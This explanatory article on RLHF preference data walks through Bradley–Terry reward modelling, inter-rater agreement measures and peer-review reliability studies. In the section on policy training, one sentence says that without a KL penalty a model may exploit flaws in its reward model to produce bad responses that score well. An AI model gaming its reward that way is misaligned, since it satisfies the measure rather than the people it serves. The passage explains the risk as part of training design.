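# How many human raters reliable preference data need

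## How human judgments become training data, and why peer review is a useful comparison

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training an AI language model on people's opinions of its answers. Raters, many of them paid workers, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices, called preference data, trains a second model to predict them, and uses its predictions to train the language model. Raters often disagree and each extra opinion costs money, so the developer has to decide how many people should judge each pair. Editors and funding agencies face much the same decision in peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers and grant proposals, and researchers have been measuring the results for decades.

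### From one choice to a trained model

Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), received a practice case with a prompt asking who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. According to Response A, Spain won in Munich on 13 July. According to Response B, England won in Berlin on 14 July. Spain actually won in Berlin on 14 July, so A contains two errors and B only one. The instructions still rank A higher, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

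A rater grades the pair on a six-step scale from −3 (A is much better) to +3 (B is much better), with no zero, and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. A rater can also mark both responses invalid. For the football pair, the instructions probably point to −2 (A is better), since A is itself misleading. Suppose five raters answer −3, −2, −2, −2 and +1, the last from a rater who simply counted the errors. Wang and colleagues average the three ratings that lie closest together and round the result, which gives −2, so the +1 does not affect the label. If the three closest ratings span more than two points, they discard the item. If the average rounds to zero, they publish the item but do not train on it.

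Little more than "A beat B" reaches the next stage, and the label doesn't show that the date or the city is wrong. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert stresses that a chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. He also notes that some early projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal for training.

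The reward model comes next. It reads a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the reward, and the developer adjusts it until its numbers account for the raters' choices. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$,

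$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Say the Spain answer has a reward of 2.0 and the England answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$ is about 0.82, so the model expects 82% of choices to go to Spain. Add ten to both rewards and the 82% stays where it is. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons can only ever pin down differences in reward, never its absolute level.

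Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the simplest version, each label adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With the rewards above, the penalty is 0.20 for a label for Spain and 1.70 for a label for England. Each label shifts the rewards in proportion to one minus its predicted probability, which is 0.18 for Spain and 0.82 for England. The less expected label therefore shifts the rewards about four and a half times as much, which is a problem when the rater chose it by mistake.

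If the football pair had one label and were the only item in the dataset, the fitted reward gap would grow without limit, because widening it always makes that label more probable. In a larger dataset, the gap is limited because one set of parameters has to score every item. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues show that if the rest of the network stays fixed, fitting that last layer is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' internal representations, each a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 for a small Llama model). A label about football therefore also shifts the scores of other factual questions, and their labels shift the football scores. This sharing is why a reward model can learn from a dataset with only one rater per item.

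The formula also uses one reward function for all raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that each response has a fixed probability of winning and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. This assumption is hard to check because the datasets open to outside researchers typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the label.

In the last stage the developer trains the language model itself to produce responses with high rewards. The quantity to maximize is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour:

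$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ is the model's response, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities for the same responses differ, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model may find bad responses that score well by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

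Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against a reward model built from their English-language ratings, which raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. A reward model built from their multilingual ratings raised the same starting model's score only to 69.8, although it had beaten the English one on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, by 82.4% to 79.9%. The two runs also used different training prompts, so the gap cannot be attributed to the ratings alone. Still, a reward model that scores higher on its own test can train a worse language model. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, but they start from the same labels.

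### What people still judge in 2026

AI models now do much of the comparing. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls AI feedback the default and estimates its price at under a cent per comparison, against $1 to $10 or more for a human comparison. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates, that human labels have high noise and low bias while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If that is right, the number of raters matters mostly for human labels, because averaging over more people reduces noise, whereas more verdicts from one AI judge repeat the same bias. The rule is only approximate, though, and human raters also share biases, such as favouring long or flattering answers, which adding more raters of the same sort doesn't remove.

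Developers still pay for human judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) as work the company engages people to do. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers preference data used during reinforcement learning, without separating human from AI sources, and feedback that users send with the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes synthetic data and data created by vendors and experienced professionals, but does not mention preference comparisons. The mix of human and AI judgments is therefore unknown outside the companies.

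Lambert thinks that the leading labs treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that automatic evaluation still needs to be checked against human labels. He cites research in which the best results came from sending the hard items to people and most of the rest to an AI. Human comparison of finished models has also become a business. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within about eight months of launching its testing service for companies.

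Despite the money involved, there is no standard way to set the number of raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, reviewed the landmark papers and found that developers answer such design questions in strikingly different ways, often with partial reasons or none. In 2022, for example, OpenAI screened applicants to rate outputs for its InstructGPT models partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, and counted agreement below 75% against them. Anthropic, the same year, did not filter on agreement and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about the same return as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Coyne traces part of this difference to what raters are meant to represent. Wang and colleagues asked for three to five raters per item because HelpSteer2-Preference, the previous dataset in the series, had done so, which does little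 to justify the number.

### How far the likeness to peer review goes

In peer review, an editor or a funding agency sends a paper or proposal to several specialists, often two to four. Each reads it alone, scores it or recommends a verdict, and writes a report. An editor, a conference chair or a committee then weighs the reports and decides whether to publish or fund. The reviewers rarely find out whether their judgments were right, since an unfunded proposal produces no results.

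Panels are small in both peer review and preference labeling because judgments are hard to collect. A careful review takes hours of a scientist's time, and Lambert estimates that adding one rater for every item in a 40,000-item dataset would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, or more. Both settings also usually lack an answer key. The football question has one, but Lambert's standard example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and no reference book can show which is better. Without a key, the obvious way to check a judgment is to compare it with another person's. Researchers who study peer review therefore put a lot of work into measuring agreement, and their methods suit preference data for the same reason.

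Raters have different backgrounds from peer reviewers, who are specialists in the subject and sometimes rivals of the author. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. They required a relevant degree for science items and work experience for programming items, with lower requirements for general items. Raters also get much more detailed instructions than most reviewers do, including which kinds of fault should outweigh others.

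Raters also judge much shorter texts than peer reviewers do. A response in that dataset averages about 1,700 characters, less than a page, while a research paper can run to dozens of pages. It is hard to say in advance which group should agree more. Short texts ought to be easier to agree on, but two good models often produce nearly the same answer, which gives the rater little basis for choosing between them.

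A peer reviewer usually scores one paper on an absolute scale, so a harsh reviewer lowers the score of every paper they review. A harsh rater who compares two responses marks both down but can still pick the same winner as a lenient rater. Pairwise comparison therefore removes differences in strictness with almost no extra effort. It doesn't remove differences in taste, so a rater who likes brevity will still consistently favour the shorter response.

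Peer review and preference labeling differ most in how the judgments are used. A committee decides on each proposal separately, so a proposal that draws three unsympathetic reviewers is rejected, whereas a reward model averages over the whole dataset, so one careless label among 40,000 does little harm. The formulas from peer review research should therefore transfer to preference data better than that research's conclusions about how many judges are enough.

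### Three purposes, three numbers

The same vote from a rater can be used for quite different purposes. Liu and colleagues observe that training and arena-style model comparison share one statistical structure, and Lambert notes that companies use their customers' votes for either, depending on the product. That makes it easy to take a panel size that worked for one purpose and use it for another where it doesn't work. The purposes to keep separate are judging one item, training a model on many items, and comparing two models.

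To illustrate the difference, suppose every rater picks the truly better response 70% of the time and the raters' mistakes are independent.

Sometimes the goal is a verdict on a single item, such as which of two responses should go into a benchmark as the correct one. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 22% of the time and a majority of five about 16%. Reducing the error requires more people to judge that item, because judgments of other items don't help. A grant committee faces the same problem when it decides on a proposal.

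The same raters can still be useful for training. On items with a clear winner, 70% of their labels are correct, and the Bradley–Terry gap settles near $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. That is smaller than it would be with perfect raters, but it has the right sign. A fixed number of ratings must then be divided between $N$, the number of items, and $K$, the number of ratings for each. For example, 40,000 ratings can cover 40,000 items once or 8,000 items five times. Rating each item once may well be better, since the reward model then trains on five times as many prompts. The case for it is weaker if the mistakes have a common cause. If the wrong 30% come mostly from a preference for long answers, the reward model will learn to score long answers higher.

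When raters compare two models, only the overall result needs to be reliable, so some individual votes can be wrong. Suppose model X gives the better response on 60% of prompts. Raters who are right 70% of the time will vote for X on 54% of them (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). With one vote on each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 54% from an even split. With 100 prompts it is about 5 points, and the result could easily be due to chance. Adding 200 new prompts would then help more than adding a second and third rater to each of the original 100. This calculation doesn't account for how many people cast the votes. If a handful of people cast all 1,000, their shared tastes could be mistaken for a property of the models, and the standard error would not reflect this.

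## What agreement, reliability and validity each measure

Statisticians have many ways to measure how well two people's judgments of the same items agree. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a 1988 comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories alone. Four are enough for most work on peer review and preference data: pairwise agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. The same votes can score 0.85 on one of them and 0.32 on another, so a report that "agreement was 0.6" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

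### From raw counts to kappa

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through an invented table of 100 two-way decisions by two people. Their example is about sorting utterances into statements and requests for information, but the counts serve just as well for choices between Response A and Response B:

| | Rater 1 picks A | Rater 1 picks B | Total |
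|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 2 picks A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater 2 picks B | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Here they match on 20 + 50 of 100 items, so agreement is 0.70. It measures how often a second rater would repeat the first rater's answer.

Two people who never read the responses would also agree on some items. Rater 1 picked A 30% of the time and Rater 2 picked it 40% of the time. If they had handed out those shares at random, both would have picked A on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of items and B on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, which makes 54% agreement by luck. Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to take this into account. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

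$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement above chance two raters achieved. The raters could have exceeded chance agreement by up to 46 percentage points and exceeded it by 16, so their kappa is 16/46, or 0.35.

Kappa is easy to misread. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, found a mean kappa of 0.17 and mistakenly explained it as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would predict. A kappa of 0.17 means that agreement was 17% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, the reviewers agree on 58.5% of manuscripts, only 8.5 percentage points more than chance would predict.

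### When both answers are equally common

In pairwise comparisons, "left" and "right" should win about equally often, provided the software shuffles which response appears where. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the formula shrinks to

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{0.5} = 2p_o - 1$$

So 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26. Ten points of agreement are worth twenty of kappa.

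The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often each rater is right. Suppose every item has a correct answer, each rater finds it with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $p_o = p^2 + (1-p)^2$ and kappa is $(2p-1)^2$. Raters who are each right 70% of the time, as in the earlier illustration of the three purposes, agree on 58% of items.

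| Pairwise agreement | Kappa | Each rater right, if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.16 | 70% |
| 63% | 0.26 | 75% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% |

Fairly good raters can therefore produce agreement figures that look poor. But the last column holds only if raters make mistakes independently, which is often not the case.

### When one answer dominates

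Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare tables of 100 yes-or-no judgments. In one, the raters agree on 40 yeses and 45 noes. Chance agreement is 50%, so their 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. In another, they agree on 80 yeses and 5 noes, which is again 85%, but chance agreement is 78%. The raters exceed chance by only 7 of a possible 22 percentage points, so kappa falls to 0.32. In a third, they agree on 90 yeses and no noes. Their 90% agreement is slightly below the 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa is −0.05.

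This happens when raters judge whether responses are harmful, because most responses aren't. It can also happen with preferences, depending on how an analyst codes the votes. Suppose the 100 items compare a strong model with a weak one, and both raters prefer the strong model on 80 items and the weak one on 5. Coded as "strong" or "weak", the votes give a kappa of 0.32. Coded as "left" or "right", with the order shuffled, the same votes give about 0.70. Both figures are correct, but only left-right coding counts the raters' shared view that one model is usually better as agreement beyond chance, while strong-weak coding counts only their agreement on which items are exceptions.

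Statisticians disagree about whether the low values are a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) reports two objections to kappa. Raters who both answer "yes" most of the time may have recognized that most cases are yeses, but kappa treats that agreement as chance. Kappa also assumes that raters always guess, which they don't. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer Bangdiwala's B-statistic, which is 0.895 for the third table. But those two raters never agreed on a "no". If their job was to find the rare bad response, they failed, and −0.05 is the more informative number.

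A practical solution is to report agreement on each answer separately, one of the measures that Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) describe for medical tests in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. In the table with 80 shared yeses and 5 shared noes, when one rater answers "yes", the other does too 91% of the time, compared with 40% for "no". These two percentages, together with how often each rater gave each answer, are easier to act on than any single coefficient.

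### More raters, missing ratings and finer scales

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both judge everything, which is rare in preference data. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with gaps in the data and with most kinds of scale. It starts from disagreement rather than agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the raters. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned to the items at random. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers judge ten items and agree on six. Of their 20 answers, 14 are zeros and 6 are ones, so random assignment would produce disagreement on about 44.2% of items. The observers disagree on 40%, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095. Alpha shows whether the data carry any information about the items, and here they carry almost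 none. For the table of 100 choices above, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa.

Kappa and alpha can give different results when raters differ in how often they use each answer. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two tables with 60% agreement. Kappa is 0.13 where both raters lean towards "yes", and 0.26 where one leans towards "yes" and the other towards "no", so the raters with the larger difference in habits get the higher score. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a reason to drop kappa altogether. Alpha pools everyone's answers before calculating chance agreement, and gives a smaller gap for these tables, with scores of 0.13 and 0.20. Vanbelle and colleagues still recommend Cohen's kappa when the same raters judge every item, but recommend a pooled version when the raters change from item to item. For a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference, with thousands of raters who each see a small part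 of it, both positions lead to a pooled measure.

Alpha can also count small disagreements less than large ones. On an evenly spaced scale, it weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the ratings. Ratings of −3 and −2 for the football pair would count as 1, and ratings of −3 and +1 as 16. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which the choice of weights changes alpha a lot. Five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale. Alpha is 0.48 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.76 if the calculation takes the order of the steps into account.

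The higher figure can overstate agreement in preference data. Two raters who give −3 and −1 prefer the same response, while two who give −1 and +1 prefer different responses, but both disagreements get the same weight because each pair is two points apart. A developer who plans to keep only the winner of each comparison should calculate alpha on the winners.

### The same score or the same ranking

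Grant reviewers give scores, and researchers usually measure the reliability of scores with the intraclass correlation. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, treat each score as the overall average, plus the quality of the proposal, plus error. If $\tau^2$ is the variance between proposals and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors, then single-rater reliability is

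$$r_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

An $r_1$ of 0.33 means that a third of the variance in one reviewer's scores comes from real differences between proposals. The rest comes from error, including chance in which reviewer was assigned. The value of $r_1$ is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by $k$ in the formula for $r_1$ gives $r_k$, the reliability of the average of $k$ reviewers' scores.

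Because $\tau^2$ appears in the formula, the result depends on the items as well as the raters, and the same raters will look less reliable when the items are all of similar quality. Vanbelle and colleagues note that for choices between two options, kappa is very close to the intraclass correlation once there are more than about 20 items, so a kappa of 0.46 can stand in for an $r_1$ of 0.46. Researchers can therefore apply the formulas for scores to preference votes, although this treats a yes-or-no answer as a point on a continuous scale.

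Reliability can refer to raters' scores themselves or only to how they rank the responses. Suppose one rater gives five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a more generous rater gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They never give the same response the same score, so pairwise agreement is zero. They rank the responses identically, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their scores is 1. The intraclass correlation above is 0.43, because it counts the constant two-point difference as error. Bornmann and colleagues warn that the ordinary correlation considerably overstates reliability whenever raters differ in their averages or their spread. Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, is also unaffected by differences in strictness.

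Which kind of reliability matters depends on who judges what. If the same two reviewers score every proposal, a harsh reviewer lowers all the scores equally and the ranking doesn't change. If different reviewers score each proposal, a harsh reviewer lowers only some of the scores, and only a measure of absolute reliability will show this. Pairwise comparison avoids the problem, but it arises again when a developer asks raters to score a response out of seven or to say whether it is safe.

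All of these coefficients compare ratings from different people. Asking the same person again later measures what Hayes and Krippendorff call stability, as opposed to reproducibility across people. *Consistency is Key* (2023) points out that language researchers routinely report agreement between annotators but rarely, if ever, report one annotator's agreement with themselves. Without repeat ratings, researchers can't tell whether 63% agreement comes from people with firm but different tastes or from people who are partly guessing.

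### Agreeing and being wrong

Bathroom scales give nearly the same reading each time the same person steps on them, so the readings are reliable, but they are not a valid measure of height. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) uses this example to separate reliability from validity, and adds that the readings remain invalid even though height and weight are correlated. Response length may be related to quality in a similar way. Longer answers are often better, so a rater who judges by length will often be right without having assessed quality.

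Two raters can agree often even when both are often wrong. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and two raters pick the longer response without reading either, except that each misjudges the length 10% of the time. They agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²), for a kappa of 0.64. The formula for independent mistakes would estimate from this agreement that each rater is right 90% of the time, but each is right only 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Two careful raters who are each right 84% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on only 73% of items, so choosing the pair with the higher kappa would select the less accurate raters.

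A large panel of raters who judge responses by length would choose the longer one nearly every time and be right on 60% of items, with almost no disagreement to reveal the errors. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong. They still regard reliability as a precondition for validity, because if coders contradict each other, some of them are wrong or the categories don't fit the data. That is reasonable when there is a correct answer, as with the winner of Euro 2024. It is less clearly true when raters compare two poems about a goldfish, because two readers can prefer different poems without either being wrong.

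All the coefficients in this section compare raters only with one another, so none can detect a shortcut that the raters share, such as choosing the longer response. Detecting one requires evidence from outside the panel, like expert answers to a sample of items, or pairs in which someone has padded the worse response.

### Where the customary cut-offs come from

The most familiar scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call a kappa of up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". When the answers are equally common, 63% agreement is therefore fair and 73% is moderate. Landis and Koch described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients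 into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same grade to 43% of patients in Winnipeg and 48% in New Orleans. These figures give kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, which both count as "fair" even though the neurologists disagreed on more than half the patients in each city.

The same words have different meanings on other scales. Erosheva and colleagues quote, as rules of thumb, the cut-offs that the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti recommended in 1994, which rate values below 0.40 as "poor" and values of 0.75 or above as "excellent". A value of 0.35 is therefore fair or poor depending on which scale the researcher cites.

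The labels also don't show how uncertain the estimates are. Vanbelle and colleagues reanalyse an example in which five obstetricians classified 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Pairs of raters agreed on 73% of the recordings on average, and Cohen's kappa, extended to five raters, was 0.45, or "moderate". The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.67, or from "fair" to "substantial". Much of the disagreement came from one obstetrician, who called 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others called 30% to 45% abnormal. Without that person, kappa rises to 0.75, so the label can depend on which raters are included when the panel is this small.

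The other well-known threshold is 0.8, with 0.67 to 0.8 as a tolerable range. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace it to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as newspaper articles. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) brought the rule to language technology when it recommended kappa to the field. Reidsma and Carletta later argued that the cut-off makes no sense for data used to train a model.

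Reidsma and Carletta tested this by simulation. They generated 3,000 examples with known correct labels, added coding errors, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the rest. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappas, and it scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated coder instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test results looked better than they were because the test labels had the same bias. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the real pattern in the data was weak. The simulation used five categories and a tiny network, so its exact thresholds don't carry over to reward models, but the mechanism does, since a reward model that has learned to favour length will also score well on held-out votes from raters who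 favour length.

When two answers are equally common, an alpha of 0.8 means that raters agree 90% of the time, far more than training on many items needs if the mistakes are random. The threshold also applies to individual raters rather than to their combined rating. Alpha doesn't systematically rise as raters are added, which Hayes and Krippendorff count among its advantages, so a panel of five should have about the same alpha as a panel of two. But the average of five ratings is more reliable than any one of them, and many datasets publish only the combined rating. The labels in a dataset with an alpha of 0.5 may therefore be considerably more reliable than 0.5 suggests.

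## How far reviewers of the same paper or grant agree

Two scientists who review the same manuscript agree only modestly better than chance. Bornmann and colleagues combined 70 coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Single-reviewer reliability averaged 0.34, so about a third of the variance in one reviewer's scores came from differences between manuscripts. A separate set of 26 kappas averaged 0.17, which is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale.

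The 0.34 is probably too high for a typical journal. It comes from a random-effects average, which assumes that true reliability varies from study to study and gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones. A fixed-effects average, which gives precise studies much more weight, is only 0.23. It is lower because larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500. The number of manuscripts in a study shouldn't affect how well reviewers agree, so the likely cause is publication bias, in which small studies with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished. Studies that didn't describe their rating scale also reported higher reliability. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that the higher figures in this literature are less credible.

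Bornmann and colleagues' averaging method, however, probably lowers the result a little. Nine of the 44 reliability figures were ordinary correlations between two reviewers, which already estimate $r_1$ without squaring. The method averages these with the square roots of the other 35 figures and then squares the mean.

The analysis found that agreement between reviewers did not clearly depend on scientific field, decade or whether the authors' names were hidden. But only three of the 44 coefficients came from reviews known to be double-blind, which is too few to rule out an effect of hiding names.

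### One grant reviewer and the average of several

Grant reviewers agree no better than paper reviewers. Most of the figures below come from an overview by Erosheva and colleagues, who also analysed two sets of proposals themselves, one from the American Institute of Biological Sciences and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The National Science Foundation figures are from Cicchetti's 1991 study and the Australian ones from two papers by Jayasinghe and colleagues. The Austrian figures are from *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012), which is based on 23,414 ratings. The Norwegian figures are from *Why do reviewers disagree?* by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), who obtained 134,991 reviews from four funders and registered their analysis plan in advance.

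| Funder | Proposals | One reviewer ($r_1$) | Panel average ($r_k$) | Reviewers per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 | about 4 |
| Australian Research Council, 2001 paper | 2,331 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| Australian Research Council, 2003 paper | 2,331 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 4.2 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 3 |
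| US National Institutes of Health | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 3 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 | 3.5–4.7 |

Every reliability figure given here for a single reviewer lies between 0.15 and 0.37, and the large data sets all give low values. However, Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite one study that put the reliability of individual reviewers at 0.80, using a model that accounted for more of the review process.

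The two columns of reliabilities are easy to confuse. Erosheva and colleagues report that reliability across the full range of proposals is "above 0.6", which indicates good agreement. Those are the 0.64 and 0.61 in the table, for the average of three reviewers. One reviewer's reliability in the same data is 0.37 or 0.34, which is poor by Cicchetti's cut-offs. Comparing the 0.6 with Bornmann and colleagues' 0.34 would make grant reviewers seem to agree far better than journal reviewers, although the single-reviewer figures are almost the same.

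### Two committees for the same paper

Running the whole review process twice with different reviewers directly measures how many decisions change, which reliability coefficients don't show. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, did this for a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They randomly split the reviewers into two committees and had both review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. Each committee assigned each of these papers at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and helps make the decision. Before the results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers and Lawrence predicted 20%. The median guess in a public forecast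 was around 30%.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at a much larger conference, with 9,122 submissions and more than 8,000 reviewers. The researchers created a second copy of each selected paper in the reviewing system and split its reviewers at random between the copies. The committees didn't know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did and had instructions to answer each set of reviews separately.

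| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.575 |

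A different committee would therefore have rejected about half the accepted papers. That is still more agreement than chance would produce, since a lottery with the 2021 acceptance rate would have replaced 77% of them.

Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which gives about 0.34 for 2021 (1 − 23.0/35.1) and 0.33 for 2014. In a pairwise comparison where left and right win equally often, a kappa of 0.34 would mean that two raters agree on 67% of items.

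The 2021 figure depends slightly on how one counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count them as agreement. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out, which raises the share of split decisions to 26.6% and lowers kappa to about 0.31. Neither choice is clearly right, though both committees would probably have rejected most of these papers, since authors were more likely to withdraw after poor reviews.

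These kappas are for whole committees, each with several reviewers, a discussion and an area chair. A single reviewer is less reliable. The correlation of 0.575 in the table is for the scores reviewers gave before discussion; for the final scores it was 0.586. From 0.586, Huang calculates a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three. Both values are well within the range in the table of grant reviewers.

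Cortes and Lawrence give a higher, often-quoted figure of 50%. They split each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general strictness and a remainder, and estimated the variances as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With strictness removed, quality accounts for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or half of the variance, and opinion particular to the reviewer accounts for the other half. Their model therefore predicts a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers, and of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, between two averages of three reviewers each. They describe the observed correlation of 0.55 between committees as consistent with 0.50, but it should be compared with 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between committees corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29, so the share of the variance that a different committee would reproduce is probably nearer 30% than 50%.

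The gap may exist because reviewers on the same committee influence each other. Huang points out that when a discussion pulls scores together, a model of this kind attributes the resulting agreement to paper quality. Reliability estimates from raters who can see each other's answers will have the same problem.

### What the split decisions looked like

Many of the splits were close calls. In 2021, area chairs could mark that a decision could go up or down a step. Counting these near misses as agreement lowers the share of split decisions from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee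 had been right.

On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Agreement among all three or four judges on a panel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least when they have talked to each other first.

The committees agreed least about rare categories. One flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on whether to flag about 96% of all 882 papers, but when one flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only 13% of the time.

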